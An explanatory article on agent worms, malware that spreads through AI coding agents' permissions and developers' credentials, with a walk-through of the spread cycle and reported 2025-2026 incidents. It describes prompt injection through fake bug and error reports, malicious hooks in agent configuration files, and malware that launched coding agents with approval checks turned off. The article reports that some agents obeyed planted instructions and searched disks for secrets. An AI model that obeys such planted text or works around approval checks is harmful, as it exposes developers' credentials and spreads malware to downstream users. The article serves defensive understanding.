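# Agent worms: self-spreading malware that uses an AI agent's access and credentials

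## What is an agent worm, and why can a coding agent carry one?

An agent worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine and, at one or more steps, uses an AI agent's permission to run commands, read stored logins, or change and publish code. Most of the concern is about coding agents, which combine a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and using online services for a software developer. Attackers targeted developers' machines long before such agents existed, because the machines hold valuable logins and the code on them ends up on other people's computers. A coding agent adds a program that uses those logins, follows instructions in ordinary language and reads a lot of text written by strangers.

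### Worms, viruses and trojans

*Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual definitions. A virus inserts copies of itself into other programs or data files, and it often runs only when somebody opens the file or runs the program. A worm is self-contained, so it needs no host file, and it usually runs without any action by the user. A trojan horse looks harmless, but a person who installs it also installs a hidden function. It does not copy itself.

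Malware rarely fits a single category. Souppaya and Scarfone judged that many, if not most, of the specimens of their day were blends, and they advised organisations not to spend much time classifying them. According to InformIT's *Strategies of Computer Worms*, members of CARO, an association of antivirus researchers, don't agree on what counts as a worm. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) starts with a strict definition, a program that spreads itself across a network through flaws in widely used services, and then loosens it to include code that hides its spread in users' ordinary activity. Agent worms fit only the looser definition. One that travels inside a software package resembles a trojan when a developer installs the package and a virus when it alters the files of other projects, but it is still a worm because it spreads without anyone deciding to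 pass it on.

Weaver and colleagues also divide worms into parts. Spread is how the worm finds and reaches its next machine. The trigger, which they call activation, is whatever starts the code running on arrival. The payload is everything the worm does apart from spreading, such as stealing passwords or deleting files. A worm doesn't need a payload, and in 2003 by far the most common case was a worm with no payload or a broken one. A worm can still spread with a bug in its payload, but usually not with a bug in its spreading code.

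How fast a worm spreads depends largely on what triggers it. The slowest worms have to persuade a person to run them. Others start when the user does something unrelated, such as restarting the machine or logging in, or when a scheduled process runs, such as an automatic update. The fastest worms start themselves by attacking a service that is always on. A worm that starts when a developer opens a project in a coding agent is in the middle group, and developers open projects many times a day. Some agents also run on build servers, the machines that automatically test, build and release code, where no person is needed to trigger the worm.

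### How a session runs

Anthropic's Claude Code is a well-documented coding agent. A language model without tools can only return text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the surrounding program, or harness, that lets the model act. The harness supplies file access, command execution, permission checks, memory and the loop that chains actions together. In that loop, the agent gathers context, acts and checks the result, and whatever a tool returns goes back to the model and informs its next choice. When a developer types "fix the failing tests", the agent may run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The developer can interrupt at any point but does not choose the steps.

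When a developer starts a session in a project's folder, the agent loads its configuration files, which it treats as instructions or settings. Some explain in prose how to build the project and which conventions to follow. Others specify which commands the agent may run without asking, or define hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Claude Code also loads notes that it saved during earlier work. The agent then reads as much of the project as the task requires and starts calling tools.

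Configuration files are useful to a worm because they persist between sessions and can be shared along with code. Each session starts without the previous one's conversation history, so an instruction the agent read on a web page normally disappears when the session ends, but an instruction in a configuration file is loaded again every time. A team can also store its settings file in the shared repository, which Anthropic presents as a convenience because everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. Some of these settings take effect only after each person marks the folder as trusted, and a few never take effect from a repository file. Those few now include the mode that bypasses permission prompts, though earlier versions of Claude Code accepted it from any settings file.

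Developers mostly use the prose files for routine project instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of security rules in such files, cites a count of 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories, of which 14.8% had any security-related content. It also cites a count of 12,110 files for the Cursor code editor, where about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. Even when a file prohibits an action, the written rule doesn't enforce the prohibition. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do.

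The whole session runs under the developer's own user account and has the same access as that account unless a sandbox restricts it. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The permission mode determines how often a person reviews an action before it happens. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits files, runs most commands, or uses its file tools outside the project folder, but Anthropic notes that a command the developer approves can still write anywhere the account can. In auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions, a separate model reviews actions instead of the developer and blocks those it judges unsafe.

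### What the account can reach

That limit still allows a lot on a working developer's machine, where the account can open the source code of every project on the disk, including private ones. The account usually also holds credentials, which are passwords, keys, tokens, logged-in sessions and anything else that proves identity to a system. Some are logins for code hosts such as GitHub, where teams keep their repositories. Others are publishing tokens for package registries such as npm and PyPI, the public stores from which developers install shared code. Anyone with a publishing token can release a new version of a package, which other people's machines will then fetch. Cloud keys allow their holder to start, change or delete an employer's servers and data, and remote-login keys give direct access to other machines.

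A program that can control the browser can also act on websites where the user is signed in, without knowing the passwords. People stay signed in for days or weeks at a time. Claude Code can optionally connect to a browser through Anthropic's Claude extension. Many developers also keep keys for model providers, which charge the key's owner for every call to a language model.

Agents sometimes expose credentials with no attacker involved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on safer file systems for agents, collects complaints from Claude Code users. One user reported that the agent had printed the contents of several stored-login files into the conversation, including at least eight tokens and passwords. Another reported that it had read files in a credentials folder that the user's settings had blocked. These are individual bug reports, so they don't show how often this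 happens. Claude Code saves its sessions as plain text on the developer's machine, so a token that appears in a conversation can stay in the log after the session ends.

The obvious remedy is to keep the secrets in a keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for passwords, keys and tokens. Claude Code keeps its own keys and tokens in the macOS keychain when one is available. On Linux it stores them in a file that only the user's account can read, and on Windows in a file that inherits the protections of the user's profile folder.

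This kind of encryption protects secrets at rest, so a thief who removes the disk from a stolen laptop finds only scrambled data. But once the user has logged in and authorised a program, the keychain decrypts the secret whenever that program requests it. The keychain may check which program is making the request, but it cannot check whether the request began with the developer or with a line of text in somebody else's repository. A prompt that appears when an unfamiliar program requests a secret is a real obstacle to ordinary malware, though much less of one when the request comes through a tool the developer has already approved. The Linux and Windows files have no such prompt, so any program that runs under the developer's account can normally read them.

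An agent can often use a developer's credentials without seeing them. Code hosts and cloud companies supply command-line tools that store a token when the developer logs in and attach it to every later request. An agent that runs such a tool can change code or start a server with all the permissions of that login. Hiding the token stops a thief from copying it to use elsewhere later, but anything that can run the tool on the developer's machine can still use the token there.

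In Anthropic's cloud sessions, for example, the agent works in a virtual machine that never receives the developer's GitHub login. A proxy outside the machine, one form of what engineers call a credential broker, attaches the login to the agent's traffic. The proxy blocks some operations, such as deleting a branch (a separate line of work within a repository), but the agent can still send new code to any branch that the repository's rules leave open to that login.

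### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is the main way for someone other than its owner to use a coding agent. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. This is possible because the developer's request, the configuration files, the contents of source files and the output of commands all reach the model as text in a single context window, which is the text the model works from at any moment. The harness can label the parts, and model developers train models to respect the labels, but the model still has to distinguish instructions from other text and can get this wrong.

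Suppose a developer asks an agent to work through the open bug reports on a public project. One report, from a stranger, contains an instruction for the agent to include a stored token in its reply. The stranger can't read the developer's disk, but the agent can, and it can also post replies. If the agent complies, the stranger gets the token without breaking into anything, because each step uses a permission the developer granted. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority tricks it into using it on their behalf. If the instruction had been to copy the whole passage into every other project the agent could write to, the bug report would have been the start of a worm.

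Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, calls AI agents "fundamentally confused deputy machines" that will mix whatever authority they receive. She advocates capability security, in which a program can use only the specific permissions it holds, but concedes that even this would help "only so much". Anthropic is more confident in its layers of approval, filtering and isolation. It says these significantly reduce the risk, but also acknowledges that no system is immune.

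The damage a successful trick does depends at least as much on the agent's authority as on how easily it is fooled. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that a model should be assessed together with its harness. A model with a malicious habit but no permissions may be inert, while a sound model that is only modestly easy to fool can do substantial harm if its harness grants too many permissions. In the attack he imagines, agents that can only draft text do no damage themselves but pass the malicious instruction along until it reaches an agent that holds cloud or repository credentials.

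### Three kinds of agent worm

Agent worms differ in what copies them, and therefore in how much they depend on the agent already on the victim's machine.

| Kind | What spreads | Part played by the victim's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Package worm | Ordinary program code, through software packages and code repositories | A trigger, a foothold or a source of secrets; the worm's own code makes the copies |
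| Prompt worm | Text that an agent reads, obeys and passes on | Essential: the agent makes the copies |
| Model-driven worm | A program that uses a language model to choose its attack on each new machine | None needed; the worm supplies or reaches its own model |

A package worm may never have to manipulate a model. If it plants a hook in a project's settings, the harness runs the command when the session opens, without any input from the model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not block that route. Shai-Hulud is the best-known campaign in which self-spreading malware tampered with the configuration files of coding agents. LeadDev's *Shai-Hulud shows engineering teams have a new AI security problem* (2026) describes it, drawing on Microsoft's analysis.

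A prompt worm depends on the model following the worm's instructions. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a laboratory attack in which the victim's agent writes the malicious text into its own most trusted configuration file, acts on it at the next restart and sends it to other agents. Copying is less reliable than it is for program code because the text passes through a model, which may refuse or reword it.

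The model-driven worm is a borderline case. It can infect a computer whose owner has never installed an AI agent, but it counts as an agent worm because it is itself an agent, a model with tools, that acts with whatever access it has gained. Model-provider keys on a victim's machine are useful to it in a way they were not to older malware, because it could use them to pay for its own model calls.

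An attacker can combine these. In March 2026, Lemmer-Webber predicted a worm that would enter through an open-source project that uses automated code review or code generation, spread to other projects with the credentials it found locally, and probably change its technique from one attack to the next. She also expected it to reach many systems whose owners had never chosen to use agents.

### How much access teams give

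Package worms and prompt worms can both do more when an agent's owner gives it broad access, and several surveys have measured how much access owners give. LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering managers, surveyed 591 engineering leaders for its 2026 report on AI. Of these, 81% said their AI tools or agents had write access to code repositories, and only 7% limited agents to read-only access. A third reported write access to email, and more than a quarter reported agents that could interact directly with cloud infrastructure. Almost a quarter had agents use the same credentials and access controls as human developers, so whoever controls such an agent has the developer's permissions. Only 15% replaced or expired agents' credentials on a schedule, and 10% withdrew access automatically when an agent no longer needed it.

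The 81% may include teams whose agents can write to one repository and teams whose agents can write to all of them, with or without a person approving each change. The managers were also describing their teams' practice secondhand, and readers of a publication about running software teams are probably keener on such tools than most.

Other surveys, run by companies with something to sell, have found similar results. 1Password, which sells tools for managing credentials, surveyed 1,000 IT, security and engineering professionals at US companies with at least 250 employees between 26 May and 3 June 2026, according to Waxell's *AI Agents Touch 2x Approved Data* (2026). 1Password's *AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* reports that 40% of the developers admitted to giving agents persistent access, which stays open after the task is done. A worm could use that access at any hour, not only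 while the developer is working on a task.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), an industry association's survey report hosted by the access-control vendor Aembit, covers opinions more than practices. In the survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and 81% agreed, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's summary, that manipulated prompts could make an agent reveal credentials. Yet 57% had moderate or high confidence that their own organisation scoped agents' access properly. People may lend an agent a human login partly to save effort. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations need between one and ten days of engineering work to set up authentication for a typical agent.

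The best check on these survey answers comes from UpGuard, a security company that examined 18,000 agent configuration files on GitHub. BriefGlance's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Coding Tools Unrestricted Access* reports that 20% of developers granted the tool unrestricted access, about 14.5% of the files allowed it to run arbitrary Python code, and almost 20% of developers let it save changes to the main version of the code without human review. SecurityBrief points out that UpGuard sells a product for finding overly broad permissions, so it too has an interest in the results. Public files may also be laxer or stricter than those inside companies. The 20% figure is compatible with LeadDev's 81% because they measure different things. Most teams in the surveys let an agent write to a repository, which is enough for a worm to leave a copy of itself there, and a smaller group has also removed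 the checks that might catch it.

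## How could it get from one developer's machine to the next?

An agent worm must complete five stages to spread from one machine to another. First, malicious material reaches a machine. Second, the material runs, or the agent obeys it. Third, it gains the use of credentials. Fourth, it writes a copy of itself where other people's tools will trust it. Fifth, another machine opens or installs that copy. A failure at any stage ends that line of infection, although the same worm may still spread elsewhere.

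An invented case shows how the stages fit together. Ines writes billing software for a small company and maintains an open-source library that formats dates in her spare time. A user reports that the library misbehaves alongside a calendar project she has never used, so she clones the project (downloads a full copy of its repository) and opens it in her coding agent. The repository already contains a worm, which got there by infecting one of the project's contributors. Karim works for a different company, and his software uses Ines's library. To reach him, the worm has to get from her laptop to his.

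### Reaching the first machine

Malicious material can reach Ines's laptop without anyone breaking into it, through something that she or her agent fetches during ordinary work. There are four common routes.

A package is the oldest of these routes. Some packages run a setup program during installation, and the rest of their code runs when the developer's own software calls it. One package usually brings in others, so Ines may install code from people whose names she has never seen. The attacker needs control of a release that somebody will install. The attempt fails if the registry removes the release in time, if the project's files specify an exact earlier version (called pinning), or if the developer's installer blocks setup programs.

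The worm reaches Ines through agent configuration files, which a cloned repository can carry along with the code. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a real change that the attacker had labelled as a routine dependency update. It added no dependencies and instead set a program to start when a developer opened the clone in any of several coding tools. Attackers can easily invent reasons for someone to clone a stranger's project. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) mentions fake recruiters who persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects.

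Extensions, such as skills and tool servers, add abilities to an agent. A skill is a bundle of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. A tool server is a program that connects the agent to an outside service, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a check of 98,380 skills from community registries that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. That is a small share, but the count doesn't account for how many people install each skill.

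An extension that was harmless when Ines installed it can also turn malicious in a later version. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public repositories that contained assembled agent set-ups. Of the 1,063 that configured tool servers, 24.5% left at least one server's version unpinned, so a later installation could fetch a release that nobody on the project had looked at. The sample favours repositories that advertise their agent tooling, and the scan covered what the files declared, not what happened when people used them. Pinning doesn't fully prevent the problem either. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Four major coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it.

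Malicious text is the easiest route for an attacker, who only needs permission to submit a bug report, a code review comment or an error message. It is also the least reliable, because it works only if an agent reads the text, treats it as an instruction and has a tool to carry it out.

| Entry route | What the attacker needs | What starts it | Must it fool a model? | Common reasons for failure |
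|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Control of a release that somebody will install | Installation, or first use of the code | No | The project stays on an older version; the installer blocks setup programs |
| Cloned repository with agent configuration files | Write access to a repository that somebody will open | Opening the folder or starting a session | Not for a hook; yes for written instructions | The developer does not trust the folder, or uses a tool that ignores the file |
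| Agent extension or tool server | Control of an extension, or of a later version of it | Installation, the start of a session, or use during a task | Only if it relies on instructions | Few people install it; the agent keeps to a clean version |
| Text in an issue, review or error report | Permission to submit text | The agent reading it during a task | Yes | The model ignores it; a person refuses the command; the agent has no suitable tool |

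### A test with fake error reports

The best-known test of the text route is Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), which named the attack "agentjacking". The test used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry publish a key in their pages so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. The key only permits sending reports, and Sentry's documentation treats it as safe to publish. But anyone who copies the key can send a fake report.

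The fake error has no effect until a developer asks an agent to fix the outstanding problems. The agent fetches the errors through Sentry's tool server, and the fake one contains text formatted like Sentry's own advice on how to resolve it. If the agent follows that advice, it runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges, and the attacker can then access cloud and code-host credentials. The danger comes from combining Sentry's tool server, which returns text written by strangers but doesn't run anything, with another tool that runs commands.

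Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations whose published keys left them open to such reports. In Tenet's controlled tests, more than 100 agents acted on the errors it had planted. It confirmed that agents ran the code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. The Hacker News (2026) reports a success rate of 85% across some of the most widely used coding assistants. It describes the tests as covering more than 100 organisations, but Tenet's own summary gives that figure as the number of agents.

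The 2,388 and the 85% shouldn't be multiplied together, because an organisation can be among the 2,388 without using a coding agent, or while using one that isn't connected to Sentry. The 85% applies to the errors in Tenet's tests. It shows that agents routinely obeyed under those conditions, but it is weak evidence about agents with stricter permissions. Tenet sells security for AI agents, and its description of the attack as "invisible to every security control" is overstated, since a refused command or a sandbox without network access would interrupt it.

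According to The Hacker News, Sentry acknowledged the issue but declined to fix it at the source, calling it "technically not defensible". It did add a filter that blocks one string of text. Sentry has a point, because a company that accepts error messages from the public can't know which sentences an agent will treat as instructions.

Agentjacking covers the first three stages of the cycle: the text arrives, the agent follows its instructions, and the developer's credentials become accessible. The attack Tenet describes does not copy itself, so it is not a worm, though a worm could use it to get in.

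### Getting it to run

When Ines opens the calendar project, her agent asks whether she trusts the folder. She says yes, because the agent can't do much for her otherwise. If the worm is in a hook, that answer may be enough to run it. Datadog Security Labs found that code from a trusted repository could run in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before the developer had typed a prompt. The model didn't have to respond, and the developer didn't have to approve a command.

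Codex now asks the user to review each hook separately from trusting the project, and again if the hook's definition changes. This blocks the most obvious route, but Datadog Security Labs got the same result in Codex through a project's tool-server settings, which did not require a second review, and in Claude Code through other project settings. It advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

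Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) points out that most teams treat configuration files as personal preferences and review them less carefully than product code, if at all. An attacker who hides a command in product code also has to wait for somebody to run that code.

A worm that relies on text has more to get past, because the model has to read the right passage and follow it, and the resulting command then has to pass whatever approval the developer has set. The usual safeguard is to ask a person each time, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that people who face constant requests get used to approving them without looking. Some projects skip this step by approving commands in advance. Kapner and colleagues found broad approvals of this kind in 67 (12.6%) of the 533 set-ups that had hooks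 or settings files, though the developer's own settings or the employer's policy may still override them.

Many attempts fail for ordinary reasons. The worm may need an operating system or software that the laptop doesn't have, or its instructions may be in a file that this particular agent never loads. The attacker in SafeDep's case had prepared for five ways of starting the program, presumably to make it more likely that a given developer would use at least one. If Ines had opened the unfamiliar project on a disposable virtual machine that held no credentials, the worm would have run but had nothing to spread with.

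### Using the developer's credentials

The worm's program is now running under Ines's account, but to spread, it needs a credential that can change something other people download. The publishing token for her date library could help it reach Karim, and so could a code-host login that can write to shared repositories. The password to her employer's billing database is valuable to a thief but wouldn't help the worm spread. If a developer publishes nothing and can write only to a private practice project, the infection stops at that developer's laptop, however many other secrets it steals.

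The worm can use an identity in two ways, which call for different remedies. One is to steal the credential by copying the token, then use it immediately or later from somewhere else. GitHub describes this as the pattern in recent attacks, in which attackers extract secrets and then publish malicious packages from a machine they control. A stolen token works until it expires or somebody revokes it, so the attacker can still release new versions of Ines's library after she deletes the calendar project and wipes her laptop.

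The worm can instead act through the agent's active login. It then never holds the secret, so a keychain or a credential broker may not stop it. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes a later technique from Tenet in which a company's own agents reroute its email and web traffic, using access the company has already given them.

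Live access is more limited than a stolen token. It works only while the agent is running with an active login, and only for what the agent's permissions allow, so it stops if Ines closes the laptop. But revoking the token may not end the problem. If the worm has left an instruction in a configuration file, the agent will load it at the next session and act with her new login. A worm may use both methods, and a stolen token still works after the machine is cleaned. In that case Ines has to revoke her credentials and clean the machine, and she has to clean it before she logs in again.

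This stage often fails because the available credential is too limited. It may have expired, cover only one repository, or be unable to change a public release without a second approval.

### Leaving a copy that others will trust

Suppose the worm finds Ines's publishing token. It fetches the current release of her library, adds itself, raises the version number and publishes the result. Microsoft found that ChainDrop, a package worm from August 2026, automated this sequence and repeated it for every package that the stolen identity could publish. ChainDrop could also use code-host credentials to put agent configuration files into repositories, which Microsoft calls a "developer-to-developer infection path". This path doesn't require installing a package, so a team that checks every package it installs can still catch the worm from a colleague's branch.

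The copy is in a place that people already trust. Karim's tools accept new versions of the library published from Ines's account, as this one was. Some registries also attach provenance, a signed record of where and how a release was built. *ChainDrop npm Supply Chain Attack Compromises Hundreds of Packages* (Dimitrov, 2026) reports that the attacker put malicious code into the maintainer's repositories and then triggered the existing release process, so the poisoned versions carried valid provenance. The provenance correctly identified the process that built them, but that process had used infected source code.

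The most common obstacle is a rule that a colleague must approve changes to the repository's main branch. The worm can then propose a change but can't merge it alone. In May 2026, GitHub introduced a similar check for npm packages, called staged publishing. A new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, so a stolen build credential is no longer enough to release it. Staged publishing only protects packages whose maintainers have opted in.

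The copy also has to work. If the altered package won't install, it infects nobody, and its users will complain quickly.

### Reaching the next machine

Karim's project accepts any compatible new version of the date library, so he gets the infected release the next time he does a routine install of the project's packages. If the project had recorded an exact version, he would have stayed on the clean release until somebody updated it, perhaps months later. By then the registry would probably have removed the infected one. The worm can keep spreading only if enough people install the infected release before it is removed.

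A copy in a repository reaches only the people who open that project, but it can stay on a rarely used branch until somebody opens it. GitGuardian notes that opening an infected branch or starting a coding session there can trigger the malware. Ines's colleagues at the billing company are therefore at risk even if none of them has ever installed her library.

The cycle then starts again with Karim's credentials. They may give the worm no way to spread further, or Karim may maintain a package with far more users than Ines's. The outbreak grows if each infected machine leads to more than one new infection on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer.

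### Why the logs look ordinary

The records look ordinary. The registry logged a new version of Ines's library released from her account, and the code host logged a small change to a settings file from the same account. On her laptop, an agent ran a command-line tool that it runs every day. Tenet told The Hacker News, "Every action in the chain is authorized." As GitGuardian points out, a service treats a valid token as authenticated access, with the authority of the identity it belongs to. When the worm acts through a live login, even the device and network address are the usual ones.

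Attackers also give malicious changes plausible labels. SafeDep found one that was labelled as a dependency update. Safety's *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* describes changes that a worm made under the coding agent's name. If a team's agents make dozens of changes a day, one more under the same name is unlikely to attract attention.

The activity can still leave signs. A stolen token may be used from an unfamiliar address. A release may have no matching change in the source repository, though this check fails if the attacker has infected the source itself. A maintainer who normally publishes once a month may seem to release every package they own within a few minutes. On the laptop, Datadog Security Labs recommends watching for programs that start from inside the project folder before the developer's first prompt. It also warns that legitimate tools can produce any one of these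 signals on the laptop, so defenders have to combine several.

### Build servers and shared repositories

Build servers can make an agent worm less dependent on the habits of individual developers than it would be if it spread only from laptop to laptop. They often run for every proposed change and may also hold the release credentials, in which case a worm that reaches one can publish itself without any human action.

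Some teams now run coding agents on these servers to review changes and answer bug reports, so the agent reads text from strangers in the same place the team keeps its release credentials. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that the version of Claude Code for GitHub's build service could expose a workflow's credentials when it processed untrusted text. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) covers related work by Elad Meged of Novee Security, who tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own repositories in their default configurations and found that Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. In one sequence, a bot read a proposed change before any person did, took commands from its description, got them approved and posted the output in public.

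Anthropic patched the flaws and paid bounties for them, but Meged found another route after each round of fixes. He blames the models less than the way harnesses combine decisions. One part of a harness approves a command because it looks safe, another publishes the output by default, and together they leak a secret. He found a similar weakness in Codex workflows whose stages share a workspace, where a later stage used whatever an earlier one had written without checking it. An infection could use that to spread from a stage with few permissions to one with more.

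GitHub recommends replacing the stored secrets on build servers with short-lived tokens that prove which workflow is running. This leaves much less for a thief to steal. But the workflow can still publish, so if malicious code gets into the source, the normal release process can publish it, as happened in ChainDrop.

Shared repositories multiply infections because one malicious change reaches everyone who opens the project. Kurmi (2026) reports in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations on 5 June 2026, after an attacker used one contributor's compromised account to push a malicious change to a single repository. The number of disabled repositories is a better measure of the disruption than of the worm's spread.

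One maintainer's publishing rights can reach even further. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that the first ChainDrop victim's credentials gave access to packages that together get more than 1.3 billion downloads a month. The number of machines is much smaller, since a single build server may download the same package many times a day. Ines's date library has far fewer users. But if the worm also writes to her employer's billing repository, it will reach every colleague who opens the infected branch, as well as the server that builds the product. That server may have publishing rights that Ines doesn't.

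## Have worms already spread through coding agents and developers' credentials?

Package worms have used credentials stolen from developers to spread since September 2025, and most that have appeared since February 2026 have also used coding agents in some way. In every documented outbreak, though, ordinary program code picked the next target and made the copies. No investigator has reported a worm in the wild whose spread depended on an agent's choices.

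An agent can have four roles in an outbreak. It is a target when the worm steals its settings, its tokens or the API keys for its model. It is a trigger when opening a project or starting a session automatically runs the worm. It provides persistence when the worm writes itself into the agent's configuration, so that the worm runs again at the next session. It would be a decision-maker if its model chose which project or person to infect next.

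In some of the best-known incidents, the malware stole credentials or opened a back door but did not copy itself, so it was not a worm. These incidents are still relevant because several involved using an agent in ways that a worm could too.

### Nx and the first Shai-Hulud waves, 2025

Nx is a popular tool for building large software projects. According to the project's advisory, summarised in Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows let the attacker steal a token for publishing to the npm registry. The attacker then published malicious versions there without changing the source code. Kurmi (2025) found that the first appeared on the evening of 26 August 2025 and that the malicious versions stayed available for just over five hours.

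On each machine, the malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q. It started any it found, with the approval checks switched off, and told the agent to search the disk for sensitive data. It then posted the results in public repositories under the victim's own GitHub account. Some of the agents refused and many complied, according to kfchou's personal blog *s1ngularity*, which gives no numbers. GitHub disabled the known repositories at 9:00 UTC the next day, CyberInsider reports, but by then they had been public for hours. In a second wave, attackers used leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

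GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) describes the Nx malware as collecting credentials and posting them, with no mechanism for infecting other packages, so it was not a worm. The agents served as a search tool, which doesn't match any of the four roles. Their judgement affected what the attacker stole but not where the malware went.

Shai-Hulud appeared about three weeks later and did copy itself. On 16 September 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected npm packages, including several from the security company CrowdStrike. When a developer installed one, the worm stole the credentials on the machine, published them in a new public repository, and used any npm access it found to infect more packages. A second version followed on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads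 a week.

Nobody has documented a role for coding agents in either wave. Both waves were worms that spread using developers' credentials, but they were not yet agent worms. Their successors spread the same way and also used coding agents.

### SANDWORM_MODE and Cline, February 2026

The earliest worm with a documented agent role is SANDWORM_MODE, which Socket disclosed on 20 February 2026, according to Hive Pro's *SANDWORM_MODE*. It came in at least 19 npm packages whose names imitated popular libraries and AI development tools, including tools for Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Developers installed the worm when they mistyped a package name or trusted a plausible one.

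According to Infosecurity Magazine, the worm stole keys for nine providers of language models. It also added a malicious tool server to the settings of AI assistants such as Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf. The server carried hidden instructions for the assistant to collect passwords and keys without telling the user. This was prompt injection in a working worm, but it was used to steal credentials. The worm's own code spread it through npm packages and GitHub repositories that it could change with the stolen credentials. It began spreading at once on build servers and after two to four days on developers' machines.

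Socket warned the companies involved before publishing its findings. Cloudflare disabled the infrastructure the attacker had rented from it, npm removed the packages, and GitHub took down the related repositories. The 19 packages are the ones the attacker planted. It is not known how many developers installed one, or how many more packages the worm infected from their machines.

Cline, a coding agent, was also compromised at about the same time. Lemmer-Webber writes that the attacker put malicious instructions in the title of a proposed change, and the project's review agent followed them. This let the attacker release a version of Cline that installed OpenClaw with full access on about 4,000 users' machines before anyone noticed. OpenClaw had no instructions to do anything further.

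This wasn't a worm, as she says, because no copy of Cline infected another project. But it combined an agent that let a stranger into a project's release process with a second agent left waiting on thousands of machines, and a worm could use both. Her figure of 4,000 is secondhand, since she was commenting on the incident and had not investigated it.

### Mini Shai-Hulud, April and May 2026

Not every worm that spring used agents. On 20 March, Eriksen (2026), in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*, listed 47 npm packages infected by a new worm less than a day after an attack on Trivy, a security scanner. He attributed both the worm and the attack to a group called TeamPCP, and described no role for agents in the worm's spread.

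On 30 April, Upwind found a worm in the official package that connects JavaScript programs to Intercom, a customer-messaging service. The worm was part of a campaign that investigators call Mini Shai-Hulud. One of its four ways of spreading was to write files, disguised as configuration for Claude, to every branch of the repositories it could reach. Upwind warned anyone who had installed the package, or merely opened an affected repository, to replace their credentials. npm withdrew the infected version, but this did not remove the files the worm had already written to those branches.

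Another wave began on 11 May with TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications. Akamai explains that the attacker tampered with stored build files that the project's release process reused. The process then published the infected versions through npm's system of short-lived publishing credentials. These credentials gave no protection because the attacker controlled the workflow that was allowed to request them.

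Within a day the worm had spread to other companies' packages. *Mini Shai Hulud* (Walton, 2026) puts the total at more than 170 packages across npm and PyPI. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* lists 65 from the automation company UiPath, all three of Mistral AI's npm packages for programmers, and the OpenSearch search engine's official JavaScript client, which had 1.3 million downloads a week. According to the newsletter writer prosperinai in *Mini Shai-Hulud*, OpenAI disclosed four days later that the attack had compromised two employees' laptops. The attacker took internal credentials, and OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates.

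VentureBeat reports that the worm stole the settings of Claude and of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, including the tokens they use to connect to outside services. It also wrote itself into the settings of Claude Code and the VS Code editor, so it survived a restart. A developer who followed the usual advice and deleted the infected package would have set the worm off again by opening the coding agent.

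On 12 May, the day after the TanStack attack, what looked like the worm's source code appeared in new GitHub repositories. Anyone could then adapt it, so a later worm with the same code may come from different people. From then on, "Shai-Hulud" is best understood as a family of programs.

A week later, on 19 May, one npm account published malicious versions of several hundred packages, most of them from the @antv collection of charting tools. Pico's *323 npm Packages Compromised in 39 Minutes* counts 639 infected versions and reports that the malware installed a hook in Claude Code. The pace proves that the releases were automated. Pico also takes it as proof of a worm, but a single account with the right to publish hundreds of packages can release them all from one machine. The number of packages in this wave indicates how much one maintainer's credentials could reach, but it is little evidence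 of how many times the worm spread from one person to another.

### Miasma and IronWorm, May to July 2026

Miasma relied less on packages and more on repositories. In early June it used stolen access to add a credential-stealing program to public projects, along with configuration files that would start it. The 73 Microsoft repositories that GitHub disabled on 5 June were part of this outbreak, although only one had received the malicious change.

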